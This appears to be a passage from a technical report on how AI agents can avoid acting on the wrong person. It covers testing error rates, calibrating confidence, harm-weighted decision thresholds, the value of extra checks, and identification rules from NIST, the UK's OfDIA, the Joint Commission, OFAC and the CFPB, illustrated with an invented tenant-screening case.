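If an agent picks the wrong person at a rate $p$, the chance that it makes no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the test needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Wrong-person rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
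|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The Chinese-names study had 80 labeled pairs, so even a perfect score would show only that a program's error rate was below about 4%.

The test cases must be independent, which usually means counting people rather than findings. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, tested an agent that compiles files on medical researchers. Two reviewers checked 507 findings and rejected 93, and none of the causes given was that a finding concerned the wrong person. If the 507 findings were independent, this would put the wrong-person rate below 0.6%. But they covered only 10 researchers, and Arvan and colleagues note that one wrong profile would spoil everything after it.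 Finding no errors among 10 people shows only that the rate is below about 26%.

The test must also use only cases in which the agent would have acted. If the landlord's agent reports a record for 4% of applicants, it takes about 75,000 searches to get 3,000 reported records. Testing more people who have records won't reduce the number of searches much, since most errors come from searches for people with no record.

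An error-free test is weaker evidence if the developer has tested several versions of the agent. If ten versions all have an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will get through 3,000 cases without an error. The final test should consist of cases that were not used in developing the agent.

Few developers will be able to verify a threshold of 99.99% by testing. They would need 30,000 error-free matches made at that stated confidence, for each kind of action and each group of people, and the labels used to check the matches would have to be wrong less than once in 10,000. When an agent says it is 99.99% sure, the last two nines are usually an extrapolation. An action that needs such certainty should depend on a stronger check, such as a unique identifier or confirmation from the person, rather than on a higher stated confidence from the same agent.

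### Recalibrating, and testing again after changes

A developer can often correct miscalibrated confidence without changing the agent. In the table of 1,000 matches, the simplest correction is to read "99%" as 96% and "95%" as 90%. Isotonic regression does this more smoothly by fitting a curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. In Dasanaike's test, it cut fuzzylink's calibration error across languages from 25 points to 1. Temperature scaling adjusts every score with a single number, typically pulling overconfident scores toward 50%. It reduced RoBERTa's average error by up to 24%, but in most cases it didn't significantly reduce the largest gaps.

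The developer has to fit the correction on one set of labeled cases and check it on another. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits it using signals, such as the agent's uncertainty in the early steps, from the entire run instead of only the final answer.

A correction can fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose matches given 99% confidence were right 96% of the time in a test where half the people were in the data. If only 5% are in the data in real use, and all the errors come from people who aren't, those matches will be right only about 56% of the time. Thresholds can fail for the same reason. When Dasanaike chose EnsembleLink's cutoff on other matching tasks instead of on voters, its F1 on voters fell from 97.5 to 92.3.

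Changing the model or its settings can matter just as much. In a separate experiment on guessing ethnicity from names, raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort cut its accuracy from 73% to 33%, and two newer GPT models did worse than the older GPT-4o. Matching may be less sensitive to such changes, but a developer should still repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, search tool or database. A fixed set of 300 hard cases is enough to catch a large decline, but too small to confirm again that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

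### When several models agree

OpenSanctions uses one language model to suggest whether two records match and another to look for reasons to distrust that suggestion. If the models disagree, a person reviews the pair. In one case, two records of a Chinese politician agreed on name, birth month and ethnicity, but the second model found that the records placed him in different provinces' delegations. Kaddour and colleagues' results support having the second model look for errors, since their agents were best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in the work.

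Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks. If two models each get 5% of pairs wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of pairs. But if half of each model's errors come from misleading records that lead both to make the same mistake, both will be wrong on at least 2.5% of pairs, ten times as many. Averaging several versions of RoBERTa did little to improve its calibration, probably because the versions shared most of their parts and made very similar predictions.

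*Beyond coauthorship* (2026) asked two Claude models whether 372 pairs of author names belonged to the same person. Each pair shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors. The larger model labeled 154 pairs as matches and the smaller one labeled 42. Both labeled the same 37 pairs as matches, but both gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for only 7 of them. The study concludes that agreement is useful for sorting cases but can't replace human review for common surnames.

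A human reviewer who sees only the same two records may make the same mistake as the models. A new detail, such as the full birth date from the court file, usually helps more than another opinion.

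## Setting how sure an agent must be for each kind of action

Suppose the landlord's agent can trust its estimate that a court record has a 27% chance of being Ortiz's if it matches his application on name, birth year and city, and a 99.3% chance if it matches on name, full birth date and city. Whether either probability is high enough depends on what the agent does next. A mistake would briefly annoy Ortiz if the agent only asks him about the record, but could get him arrested if the agent reports him to the police.

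Let $B$ be the benefit of acting when the agent has the right person and $H$ the harm of acting when it has a stranger, both compared with doing nothing. At a match probability of $p$, acting is worth $pB - (1-p)H$ on average. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B},$$

so the right-hand side is the identity threshold. Only the ratio of $H$ to $B$ matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for criminal verdicts. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only above 90%.

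The table applies the rule to Ortiz, with invented values.

| Action | $H$ | $B$ | Identity threshold | Met at 27%? | Met at 99.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the applicant about the record | 0.1 | 1 | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse the tenancy | 20 | 1 | 95% | No | Yes |
| Report him to the police | 999 | 1 | 99.9% | No | No |

When the agent is 27% sure it has the right person, it may only ask. Refusing at that point would on average do about 14 times as much harm as a correct refusal does good.

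Developers can only estimate how many times as bad a wrongful refusal is as a correct one is good, but a rough ratio is enough when the agent is 27% or 99.3% sure. Changing $H$ from 20 to 10 would put the threshold at 91%, and changing it to 40 would put it at 98%, so the decision in both cases would stay the same. To get a rough ratio, a developer can borrow a question from medicine. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking doctors how many patients they would send for a biopsy, at most, to find one cancer. A developer could similarly ask a landlord how many correct refusals it would take to make up for one wrongful refusal.

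An action can meet the identity test and still be unjustified. For example, the court may have dismissed the case, or the law may bar landlords from using a record that old. If the record is 99.3% likely to be Ortiz's and, independently, 95% likely to be accurate, the chance of both is about 94%, which is too low for a landlord who wants to be 95% sure before refusing him.

### When a check is worth its price

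The agent can also check first. Suppose that the full court file would settle whose record it is, at a cost of $c$. The agent then acts only if it has the right person, so checking is worth $pB - c$ on average. That beats doing nothing when $p$ is above $c/B$, and beats acting at once when $p$ is below $1 - c/H$. The check is therefore worth its price when

$$\frac{c}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{H}.$$

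If ordering the file lowers the payoff by 0.05, a twentieth of the benefit of a correct refusal, the agent should order it before refusing whenever the match probability is between 5% and 99.75%. At 99.3%, which already meets the 95% threshold for refusal, refusing at once is worth 0.85 on average, while ordering the file first is worth 0.94. The threshold is therefore enough by itself only when no easy check is available.

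Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, do nothing or order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a lower "testing" threshold and an upper "test-treatment" threshold, and a test is worth ordering only when the probability of disease is between them.

Most checks leave some doubt. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's worth as the average improvement its possible answers make to the decision, minus what is lost by asking. Suppose the agent is 27% sure of the match and can get only the full birth date from the court. There is a 27% chance that the date agrees, which would raise the match probability to 99.3% and make a refusal worth 0.85. Otherwise the agent does nothing. The date is therefore worth about 0.23, and the agent should request it if asking would lose less than that.

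A check is useless if it can't change the agent's decision. For example, if a match on a common occupation triples the odds that the agent has the right person, the probability rises from 27% to 53%, which is still too low for the agent to be allowed to refuse.

But two such checks can be worth making together. If each check multiplies the odds by 10 when it agrees, the first raises a 27% probability to 79% and the second raises it to 97%. Dong and colleagues' method evaluates only the next question, so it would give each check a value of zero and stop. In their tests, it still matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, but not telling people apart.

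An agent also has to recognize which detail would change its decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models planning tasks in which somebody else held facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others looked just as important but made no difference. For example, one vehicle's early return time affected the best plan, but another's didn't. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. When human participants answered an agent that had submitted a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A developer should therefore decide in advance which detail the agent must check before each action, and shouldn't assume that asking a person will always reveal it.

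### Five actions for magazine subscribers

*Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (Tepping, 1968) applied cost-based thresholds to matching magazine subscription orders with publishers' lists of subscribers. One publisher's staff estimated what each action would cost if the order and the subscriber record belonged to the same person, and what it would cost if they didn't.

| Action | Cost if same person | Cost if different people | Cheapest at a match probability of |
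|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as a match | $0.00 | $6.01 | Above 92% |
| Treat as a match for now and find out more | $0.41 | $1.13 | 64–92% |
| Wait and find out more | $0.77 | $0.77 | Never |
| Treat as different for now and find out more | $0.82 | $0.41 | 19–64% |
| Treat as different | $2.59 | $0.00 | Below 19% |

If the publisher could only accept or reject a match, the threshold would be 6.01 / (6.01 + 2.59), or 70%. The option to find out more raises it to 92%.

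Tepping estimated that these intervals would cut the total cost for a sample of about 10,000 orders from $1,800 to about $950. The true saving may be smaller, because Tepping used the same sample to choose the action for each kind of pair and to estimate the saving. Tepping accepted that estimates of the costs of errors would often rest on judgment, but thought even rough guesses were extremely useful.

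The second and fourth actions are provisional. Agents can often act provisionally too, such as by freezing an account instead of closing it, or holding an apartment for two days while the court sends the file.

### Fixing the error rates instead of the costs

In Fellegi and Sunter's method, the user sets two error limits instead of estimating how bad each kind of error is: the share of non-matches that the program may wrongly accept, and the share of true matches that it may wrongly reject. The program ranks every pattern of agreement by the ratio of its m-probability to its u-probability. It accepts patterns from the top of the list until the next one would break the first limit, and rejects patterns from the bottom until the next one would break the second. These stopping points are the upper and lower cut-offs, and a human reviews everything between them.

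The next table uses the invented m and u values for birth date and city among records that already have the applicant's name. In it, the agent may accept at most 0.001% of namesakes' records and reject at most 1% of the applicants' own.

| Full birth date | City | Share of applicants' own records | Share of namesakes' records | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 77.6% | 0.0005% | Accept |
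| Agrees | Differs | 19.4% | 0.005% | Human review |
| Differs | Agrees | 2.4% | 10% | Human review |
| Differs | Differs | 0.6% | 90% | Reject |

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer cases undecided. Their full rule splits borderline patterns at random to meet the chosen error rates exactly. Many cases can still need review. The index holds about 50 records of other men called Daniel Ortiz, and a reviewer would see about five of them for this applicant. Looser limits of 0.01% and 4% would leave nothing to review.

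The cut-offs don't depend on the prior, because each error rate concerns only true matches or only non-matches. This suits someone merging two large files whose overlap is unknown, but it is a drawback for an agent about to act on one person. The rule would accept a record in the first row whether the index held a million records or 100 million, even though the larger index would lower the match probability from 99.3% to 57%. Fellegi and Sunter point out that their result would change if the aim were to minimize total losses, and suggest that losses could guide the choice of error rates.

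The actual error rates can also be far from the chosen ones. Lahiri and Law (2015), in *Analysis of Statistical Models with Linked Data*, set the limit on false matches at 0.5%. With m and u values taken from historical data, the program accepted 272 of 3,270 non-matches (about 8%) as matches in one dataset. With values estimated from the dataset itself, it accepted only one non-match but found only about half of the true matches. In the Los Angeles test of frequency weights, where the true matches were unknown, Winkler chose both cut-offs by judgment.

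### Leaving a case undecided

Computer scientists call the right to give no answer a reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and no answer has a loss of $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no decision. The program says yes if the probability of yes is above $1-c$, says no if it is below $c$, and otherwise doesn't answer. When $H$ and $B$ are both 1, a perfect check is worthwhile in the same range where the program doesn't answer. The program only has to determine which side of a cut-off the probability falls on, not its exact value. If $c$ is 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to a yes.

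*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to hold back. One is ambiguity, as when two men called Daniel Ortiz fit the application about equally well. The other is novelty, when a case is unlike those the developer used to train or test the program. If the landlord's agent meets its first court record from a country with different naming customs, its m and u values may not apply, so it should hold back even if the formula gives 99%.

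### Whether the model will keep to a threshold

A developer could write the threshold into the agent's instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends this for question-answering tests, and adds that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect real-world harm.

In tests, models have mostly ignored such instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a stated number of points, up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models kept answering nearly everything. When the researchers withheld answers whose stated confidence fell below the correct threshold, all ten models did better on the hardest test. They still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering, so their stated confidence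 was often too high as well.

An agent that often declines to act may still ignore the threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Instructing them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An agent could therefore look cautious in a test and still require no more certainty to report somebody to the police than to send a reminder.

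*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence influences whether models abstain, and estimated the threshold that each model seems to use. But no developer chose these thresholds for a particular action. Training may make models follow a chosen threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first single model trained to follow whatever confidence target the user states. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that makes answering worthwhile only above the requested threshold, but warns that this doesn't ensure that a model's confidence will match its true chance of being right.

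These experiments tested answers to questions rather than matches between people. For now, having ordinary code compare the match probability with the threshold, and block the action if the probability is too low, is safer. That probability must be calibrated on similar cases, because Moon found that an outside threshold calibrated on one set of questions could do worse on another set than a simple instruction to answer or abstain.

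### Fixed lists and compulsory checks

A company could instead require certain identifiers to match before an action, as many official rules do. A list such as "full name and full birth date" is easy to audit, needs no estimate of harm, and still works when the agent is overconfident. But the same list gives much less certainty in a large index than in a small one. It can also be too strict. For a very rare name, a matching birth year and city may be enough, but an agent required to match the full birth date would still discard the record. A fixed list works best when a developer derives it from a threshold, using the largest index and the most common names the agent will encounter.

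Others hold that an agent should check that it has the right person, however likely that already is. Zhao and colleagues' look-or-ask standard requires this before permanent actions, and a puzzle in legal philosophy supports it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, 100 prisoners are in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard, and nobody knows which prisoner took no part. Each is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think that this isn't enough to convict any of them. An agent with a 95% threshold would report all 100, even though one must be innocent.

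One reply is that a decision needs reasonably complete evidence as well as a high probability. For an agent, this would mean that 99% isn't enough if it could check the court file with a phone call. Another reply is that the intuition is a bias, since courts readily believe eyewitnesses, who are often wrong. Courts don't always share the intuition. Some American appeal courts have accepted a DNA database match alone as sufficient for a conviction when a coincidence was extremely unlikely.

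For seriously harmful actions, the cost-based rule and the compulsory check nearly always agree. If a check has a cost of 0.05, it is worth making before a police report at any match probability up to 99.995%. A compulsory check can also catch a mistake in the probability itself, such as a name counted twice. The two rules differ when a mistake would do little harm, because a compulsory check then wastes people's time, and when no check is possible, because requiring one can forbid an action that would do much more good than harm.

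### Standards of proof

Courts also demand more certainty for more serious decisions. They rarely put numbers on their standards of proof, but scholars have interpreted "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in civil cases, as more than 50%, "clear and convincing evidence" as around 75–80%, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" as perhaps 95%.

Burger (1979) explains the purpose of these standards in *Addington v. Texas*, a US Supreme Court opinion about committing a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. A standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The Court held that the ordinary civil standard was too low, because the person facing confinement stood to lose far more than the state did. But it did not require the criminal standard, because doctors and relatives would have continuing chances to correct a wrongful commitment, and a seriously ill person might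 be worse off without treatment.

These considerations fit the rule based on $H$ and $B$. A good chance of correction lowers $H$, and a benefit to the person concerned raises $B$. Ortiz may never see the screening report, and he gains nothing from a refusal. This helps to justify requiring 95% certainty before refusing him an apartment, even though a court, where he could answer the claim, would decide a lawsuit over unpaid rent at just over 50%.

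A threshold limits the share of actions that affect the wrong person, but doesn't determine it. The English jurist Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) argues that a 91% threshold, which many readers take this to mean, won't produce that ratio of errors. Likewise, a calibrated agent that refuses only on matches of at least 95% will be wrong in at most 5% of its refusals. If nearly all of those matches are at 99.3%, it will be wrong in about 0.7%. The number of true matches it misses depends on how many fall below 95%.

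### Harm to somebody who gains nothing

A landlord who counts only his own losses might put the harm of wrongly refusing Ortiz at 0.5, for the trouble of finding another tenant. That would lower the threshold from 95% to 33%. The formula works only if $H$ includes the harm to everyone affected.

Even with the right $H$, the rule lets a large benefit to one person outweigh a serious harm to another who never agreed to the risk. Burger's argument suggests giving that harm extra weight. If the landlord's agent counted harm to Ortiz double, the threshold for refusing him would rise from 95% to 98%. Neither the landlord nor the screening company should set the threshold alone, since both gain from a low one. Showing Ortiz the record before the decision helps more than any change to the weights, because he can say whether it is his.

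### Emergencies

Sometimes waiting is harmful too. Suppose a hospital's agent can stop a drug that is poisoning a patient named Maria Lopez, but another patient with that name needs the same drug to survive. If $H$ and $B$ are both 50, the threshold for acting without any possible check is 50%. Now suppose that a nurse can confirm the patient's identity in ten minutes, and that this delay would lose an amount $D$ of the benefit. The agent should skip the check only when

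$$p > \frac{H}{H+D}.$$

If the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, $D$ is 5 and the agent should act at once only if it is more than 91% sure. If the delay halves the benefit, $D$ is 25 and the threshold falls to 67%. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) accounts for delay similarly, by reducing an agent's reward each time it looks something up.

An emergency lowers the threshold only for the action that can't wait. It doesn't justify sending both patients' records to every ward. The agent can usually also alert a human immediately, which does little harm even if it has the wrong Maria Lopez.

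### Errors that add up

An agent that takes 10,000 actions at a match probability of 99% will act on the wrong person about 100 times. If the harms simply add up, the volume doesn't change the threshold, because each action is still worth its risk. But a company may decide to tolerate no more than one wrongful refusal a year. If it refuses 2,000 applicants a year, its match probabilities must average at least 99.95%.

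When several harms fall on the same person, the combined harm is often greater than the sum of each alone. If 20 landlords use the same screening company, one false match can get Ortiz rejected for all 20 apartments. That could leave him homeless, whereas a single rejection would be a setback. The company should therefore set $H$ based on what happens when every customer receives the same error, which calls for a higher threshold than any one landlord would choose.

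### Small steps toward a serious harm

An agent might save a court record to Ortiz's file, mention it in a summary and send the summary to the landlord, who then refuses to rent to him. Each step looks minor, and the agent might apply a 9% threshold to all of them.

The formula gives a different answer if it includes what the landlord will do. Suppose he refuses six in ten applicants whose summaries mention a record, whether or not the record is theirs. The mention then carries 60% of the harm of a wrongful refusal and 60% of the benefit of a correct one. The ratio of harm to benefit is the same as for the refusal itself, so the threshold is still 95%. Splitting a harmful action into small steps, or leaving the last step to a human, doesn't lower the threshold unless somebody checks the identity again along the way.

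The harm from questions can also add up. If the agent asks Ortiz's employer, his previous landlord and a neighbor about an eviction, it has spread an accusation to three people who may believe it. The 9% threshold applies to asking Ortiz himself in private.

### An illustrative set of thresholds

The values of $H/B$ below are invented, and a developer would have to replace them with estimates for their own setting. The checks apply even when the match probability is above the threshold. They matter most in the last rows, where a stated probability of 99.9% is hard to confirm by testing.

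| Action | $H/B$ | Identity threshold | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an employee a colleague's contact card | 0.05 | 5% | Show every match |
| Ask an applicant privately about a court record | 0.1 | 9% | Confirm that the message will reach the applicant, and leave out private details from the record |
| Send a routine reminder with no private details | 1 | 50% | Confirm that the search returned every match |
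| Freeze an account for a day | 9 | 90% | Compare a detail that separates namesakes, and notify the account holder |
| Refuse a tenancy because of a court record | 20 | 95% | Get the full birth date from the court file, and let the applicant respond |
| Send private documents | 49 | 98% | Have the user confirm the recipient's full name and address |
| Close an account and delete its data | 99 | 99% | Match the account number, and get confirmation from the authenticated account holder |
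| Publish an accusation about a named person | 999 | 99.9% | Match a unique identifier, ask the person for a response, and have a human decide |
| Report a named person to the police | 999 | 99.9% | Match a unique identifier or equally strong evidence, and have a human decide |

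## What identification standards in other fields require

The thresholds in the last table are invented, but governments, hospitals, banks and armies have real rules for deciding whether they have the right person. None of the six standards below sets a minimum match probability. Some list the evidence someone must check, and others describe the required certainty with words such as "reasonable". Only the US guidelines on digital identity give numerical limits for errors, and those limits apply to people who have come forward to be identified.

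### Proving an identity online in the United States

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, cover people who use US government systems over a network. In the volume on enrollment, Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) divide the identity check into three steps. The identity provider, which may be a company or an agency, first collects enough details to single out one person among those it serves. It then confirms that the evidence of identity is genuine and the details are accurate. Finally, it checks that the evidence belongs to the applicant.

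There are three identity assurance levels.

| Level | Evidence | How the applicant shows that it is theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of fair, strong or superior evidence | For example, by returning a code sent to a confirmed address, or by a face comparison |
| 2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong pieces, or one superior piece | By a face comparison, a secure login or, for strong evidence, a code sent by post |
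| 3 | Same as level 2 | By a face or other biometric comparison, during a session with a trained employee |

A student or employee ID card can count as fair evidence. Strong evidence has a photograph or other biometric and comes from an issuer under regular public oversight. Superior evidence, such as an electronic passport, also has a digital signature that proves who issued it. At every level, the provider must check a government identifier, such as a passport number, against a reliable source.

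Level 3 requires the same documents as level 2, but the applicant must also attend an on-site session with a trained employee, who takes part in person or by video, and the provider keeps a biometric sample. For serious actions, an agent's developer could likewise require a different kind of check instead of more evidence of the same kind.

### How NIST limits biometric errors

Temoshok and colleagues set these limits for automated checks.

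| Error | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Matching an applicant to somebody else's face or fingerprint in a single comparison | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failing to match an applicant to their own | 1 in 100 |
| Wrongly finding an applicant in a search of a whole database | 1 in 1,000 searches |
| Accepting a fake document | 1 in 10 |
| Rejecting a genuine document | 1 in 10 |

Biometric performance for any sex, age group or skin tone can be at most 25% worse than for everyone together.

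The chance that a match is right depends on how many strangers are compared as well as on the error rate, so the first limit doesn't make every match 99.99% likely to be right. Suppose one applicant in 100 is an impostor with a randomly chosen stolen passport. The face comparison would let through about one impostor per million applicants, so about 99.9999% of matches would be right. (Real impostors get through more often, because they can choose a passport whose owner looks like them.) Now suppose an agent compares one photograph with a database of a million faces at the same error rate. It would match about 100 strangers, so each match would have only about a 1% chance of being right, even if the right person was in the database.

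NIST therefore has a separate limit for searches, which the provider must test on a database at least 90% as large as the real one. Even this limit allows many false matches when true ones are rare. Suppose a provider searches for 100,000 new applicants to see whether any already have an account under another name, and 100 of them do. At the limit, a provider that finds all 100 will also wrongly flag about 100 others, so half of its matches will be wrong. NIST requires a human to review such a match before the provider can refuse an applicant because of it.

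For applicants who fail a check, NIST recommends that providers offer a trusted referee, a trained person who can consider other evidence, such as proof of a recent name change. Someone who knows the applicant may also be able to vouch for them. Every provider must have a complaints process that is easy to find and use.

Two of NIST's other rules would also suit agents. When an applicant passes, the provider must notify them at a confirmed address and explain what to do if they never applied, which gives the real person a chance to find out if an impostor got through. The provider must also keep failed applicants from working out which of their details were right. If an agent tells a caller that the street matches but the birth date doesn't, a fraudster learns which answer to correct.

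### The UK's levels of confidence

The UK government's counterpart is Good Practice Guide 45, which its Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) maintains. Version 1.0 took effect on September 2, 2026, and services already certified have at least 15 months to switch, according to OfDIA's *Commencing transition from 0.4 to 1.0* (2026).

OfDIA's *How to check someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026) describes five checks. An organization assesses how strong the evidence is and whether it is valid. It also assesses whether the identity has existed over time, is at high risk of fraud, and belongs to the person claiming it. The rules stayed the same in the final version, according to OfDIA's *Final release of the 1.0 trust framework* (2026).

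Each check has a score of up to 4, except the fraud check, which goes up to 3. A set of minimum scores is called a profile, and meeting a profile gives one of four levels of confidence. Each level has several profiles, and the table shows one for each that uses a single piece of evidence.

| Confidence | Impostors that this level adds protection against | Strength | Validity | History | Fraud | Belongs to claimant |
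|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | People with no connection to the real person | 3 | 2 | – | – | 1 |
| Medium | People with private information, such as an employer's HR staff | 3 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| High | Friends and family, and people who don't match the photograph | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Very high | People disguised as the real person | 4 | 4 | – | – | 4 |

A UK photocard driving licence scores 3 for strength and a UK biometric passport scores 4.

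OfDIA tells organizations not to add the scores together. If they did, a high score for a passport could make up for never checking who was holding it. Agents can make a similar mistake when they let many pages that agree on a name and a city make up for the lack of a birth date.

An organization that uses several documents must get them from different issuers, or from one issuer that checked the person's identity in a different way each time. It must also link the documents to one another. In OfDIA's example, a bus pass shows a photograph and an address but no name, and a passport shows a photograph and a name. The organization can use them together once it has checked that the photographs match.

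The guide has four scores for whether an identity belongs to the claimant. For the lower two, it accepts answers to personal questions as proof. NIST forbids this, so specialists disagree about how much such answers prove. The guide sets no numerical limit on biometric errors, but it requires their number to be appropriate for the organization's "security and usability needs" and, for the upper two scores, to be based on industry best practice. If the evidence falls short, an organization can ask for more, do further checks or settle for a lower level. OfDIA warns against demanding a higher level than the risk justifies, because this can unfairly exclude people.

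Under both standards, knowing a national identification number does not prove identity, since other people may know it. A caller who recites Daniel Ortiz's Social Security number may be someone else. But the number is excellent evidence that two records belong to one person, so a court record with Ortiz's number is very probably his.

### Two identifiers for hospital patients

The Joint Commission accredits hospitals in the United States. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, require staff to use at least two identifiers, such as a medical record number or a telephone number, when they treat a patient. The goals replaced an earlier set without adding new requirements, according to OR Manager (2025).

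Staff can't use a room number or a patient's location as an identifier. The Joint Commission's *Two Patient Identifiers* defines an identifier as information "directly associated with an individual", and a room number is associated with a room. If the hospital moves Maria Lopez and gives her room to somebody else, the number on her old paperwork will still look right but will lead staff to the wrong patient.

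Agents use many details that work like room numbers, such as the top search result, row 14 of a spreadsheet or "the customer who called yesterday". These can help an agent find a record, but they shouldn't count as confirmation that it has the right person, because the same detail could refer to someone else a minute later.

The Joint Commission explained in its earlier *National Patient Safety Goals* that the rule has two purposes, to identify the patient reliably and to match the treatment to that patient. Staff must label blood samples in the patient's presence because a nurse who has correctly identified Maria Lopez can still put Lopez's label on another patient's tube. Likewise, an agent can identify the right customer and then enter another customer's account number in the tool that closes accounts.

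Hospitals sometimes treat patients whose names they don't know. The Joint Commission describes giving an unresponsive emergency patient a temporary name and number, which staff use to match blood samples and medication orders to the patient until they can make a formal identification. Staff can give the right blood without knowing who the patient is, as long as they are sure the sample came from the patient receiving the blood. Similarly, an agent that answers a question in an existing email thread may not need the sender's legal name, as long as its answer contains nothing private.

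The Joint Commission requires hospitals to verify the patient, the procedure and the site before an invasive procedure, with the patient's help where possible. Immediately before the procedure starts, the whole team must pause and agree on all three. The Commission sets no acceptable error rate, but breaking these rules can count against a hospital's accreditation.

Two identifiers give much more certainty in a hospital than in a large database. With the invented frequencies used earlier, the chance that a hospital with 500 other patients has a second Daniel Ortiz with the same birth date is less than one in 700,000. An index of 100 million records would contain, on average, about 0.27 other people with his name and birth date. The identifiers also need to be independent, which the rule doesn't guarantee. For example, a father and son may share both a name and a telephone number.

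### Possible matches with a sanctions list

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organizations that Americans generally can't do business with. Its published guidance for a bank whose software finds a possible match is roughly as follows.

1. Check that the match is with OFAC's own list or a sanctioned country. Screening software often includes other lists.
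2. Check that both names belong to the same kind of thing. A customer who is a person can't be a listed ship or company.
3. Compare the names. If only one of two or more names matches, such as the surname, the match isn't valid.
4. Compare the complete list entry with everything known about the customer. An entry may include an address, nationality, passport number, birth date, place of birth and aliases. If much of this is missing for the customer, get it before going on.
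5. If there are several similarities or exact matches, contact OFAC. Otherwise, the match isn't valid.

The fourth step is the most useful for agents, because the bank looks for missing details, such as a birth date, before it decides. The final step lets the bank ask somebody better informed. An agent usually has nobody like that to ask about a court record or a news article, although a court clerk may be able to help.

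OFAC doesn't define how many similarities are enough, and its steps for checking a match don't cover how much a conflicting detail should count. A bank that only counted similarities could confuse the two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list. Banks also have a reason to be cautious about dismissing a match, since they can be penalized for dealing with a listed person even if they didn't realize who the person was.

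### "Maximum possible accuracy" in consumer reports

Landlords and employers in the United States often buy reports on applicants from screening companies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires these companies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the applicant. The standard applies to a company's procedures, so a single wrong match doesn't necessarily break the law.

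In the advisory opinion *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, held that a company breaks the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it assigns records to people by first and last name alone. If a source gives only names, the company must find other identifying details elsewhere or leave the record out. Mistaken identity was one of the reasons for the law. The opinion cites Senator William Proxmire, who introduced an early version in 1968 and gave the example of a person who can't get credit because of something a namesake did.

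The CFPB pointed out that name-only matching is probably riskier for Hispanic, Asian and Black people, because they share surnames more often. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population.

Matching a name and one other detail may not be enough, and the CFPB's opinion didn't list identifiers that would always satisfy the law. In 2019 the CFPB took action against a company that matched criminal records using a name and either a birth date or an address, because people with common names can share those too. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2018 that the tenant-screening company RealPage required an exact match only on the surname, accepted looser matches on first name, middle name and birth date, and gave some landlords criminal records that belonged to people other than the applicant.

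On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew the opinion along with 66 other guidance documents. This removed the regulator's interpretation but didn't change the Act, so companies must still follow reasonable procedures, and the people they report on can still sue. A landlord who refuses an applicant because of a report must also tell the applicant, who has the right to dispute errors in the report.

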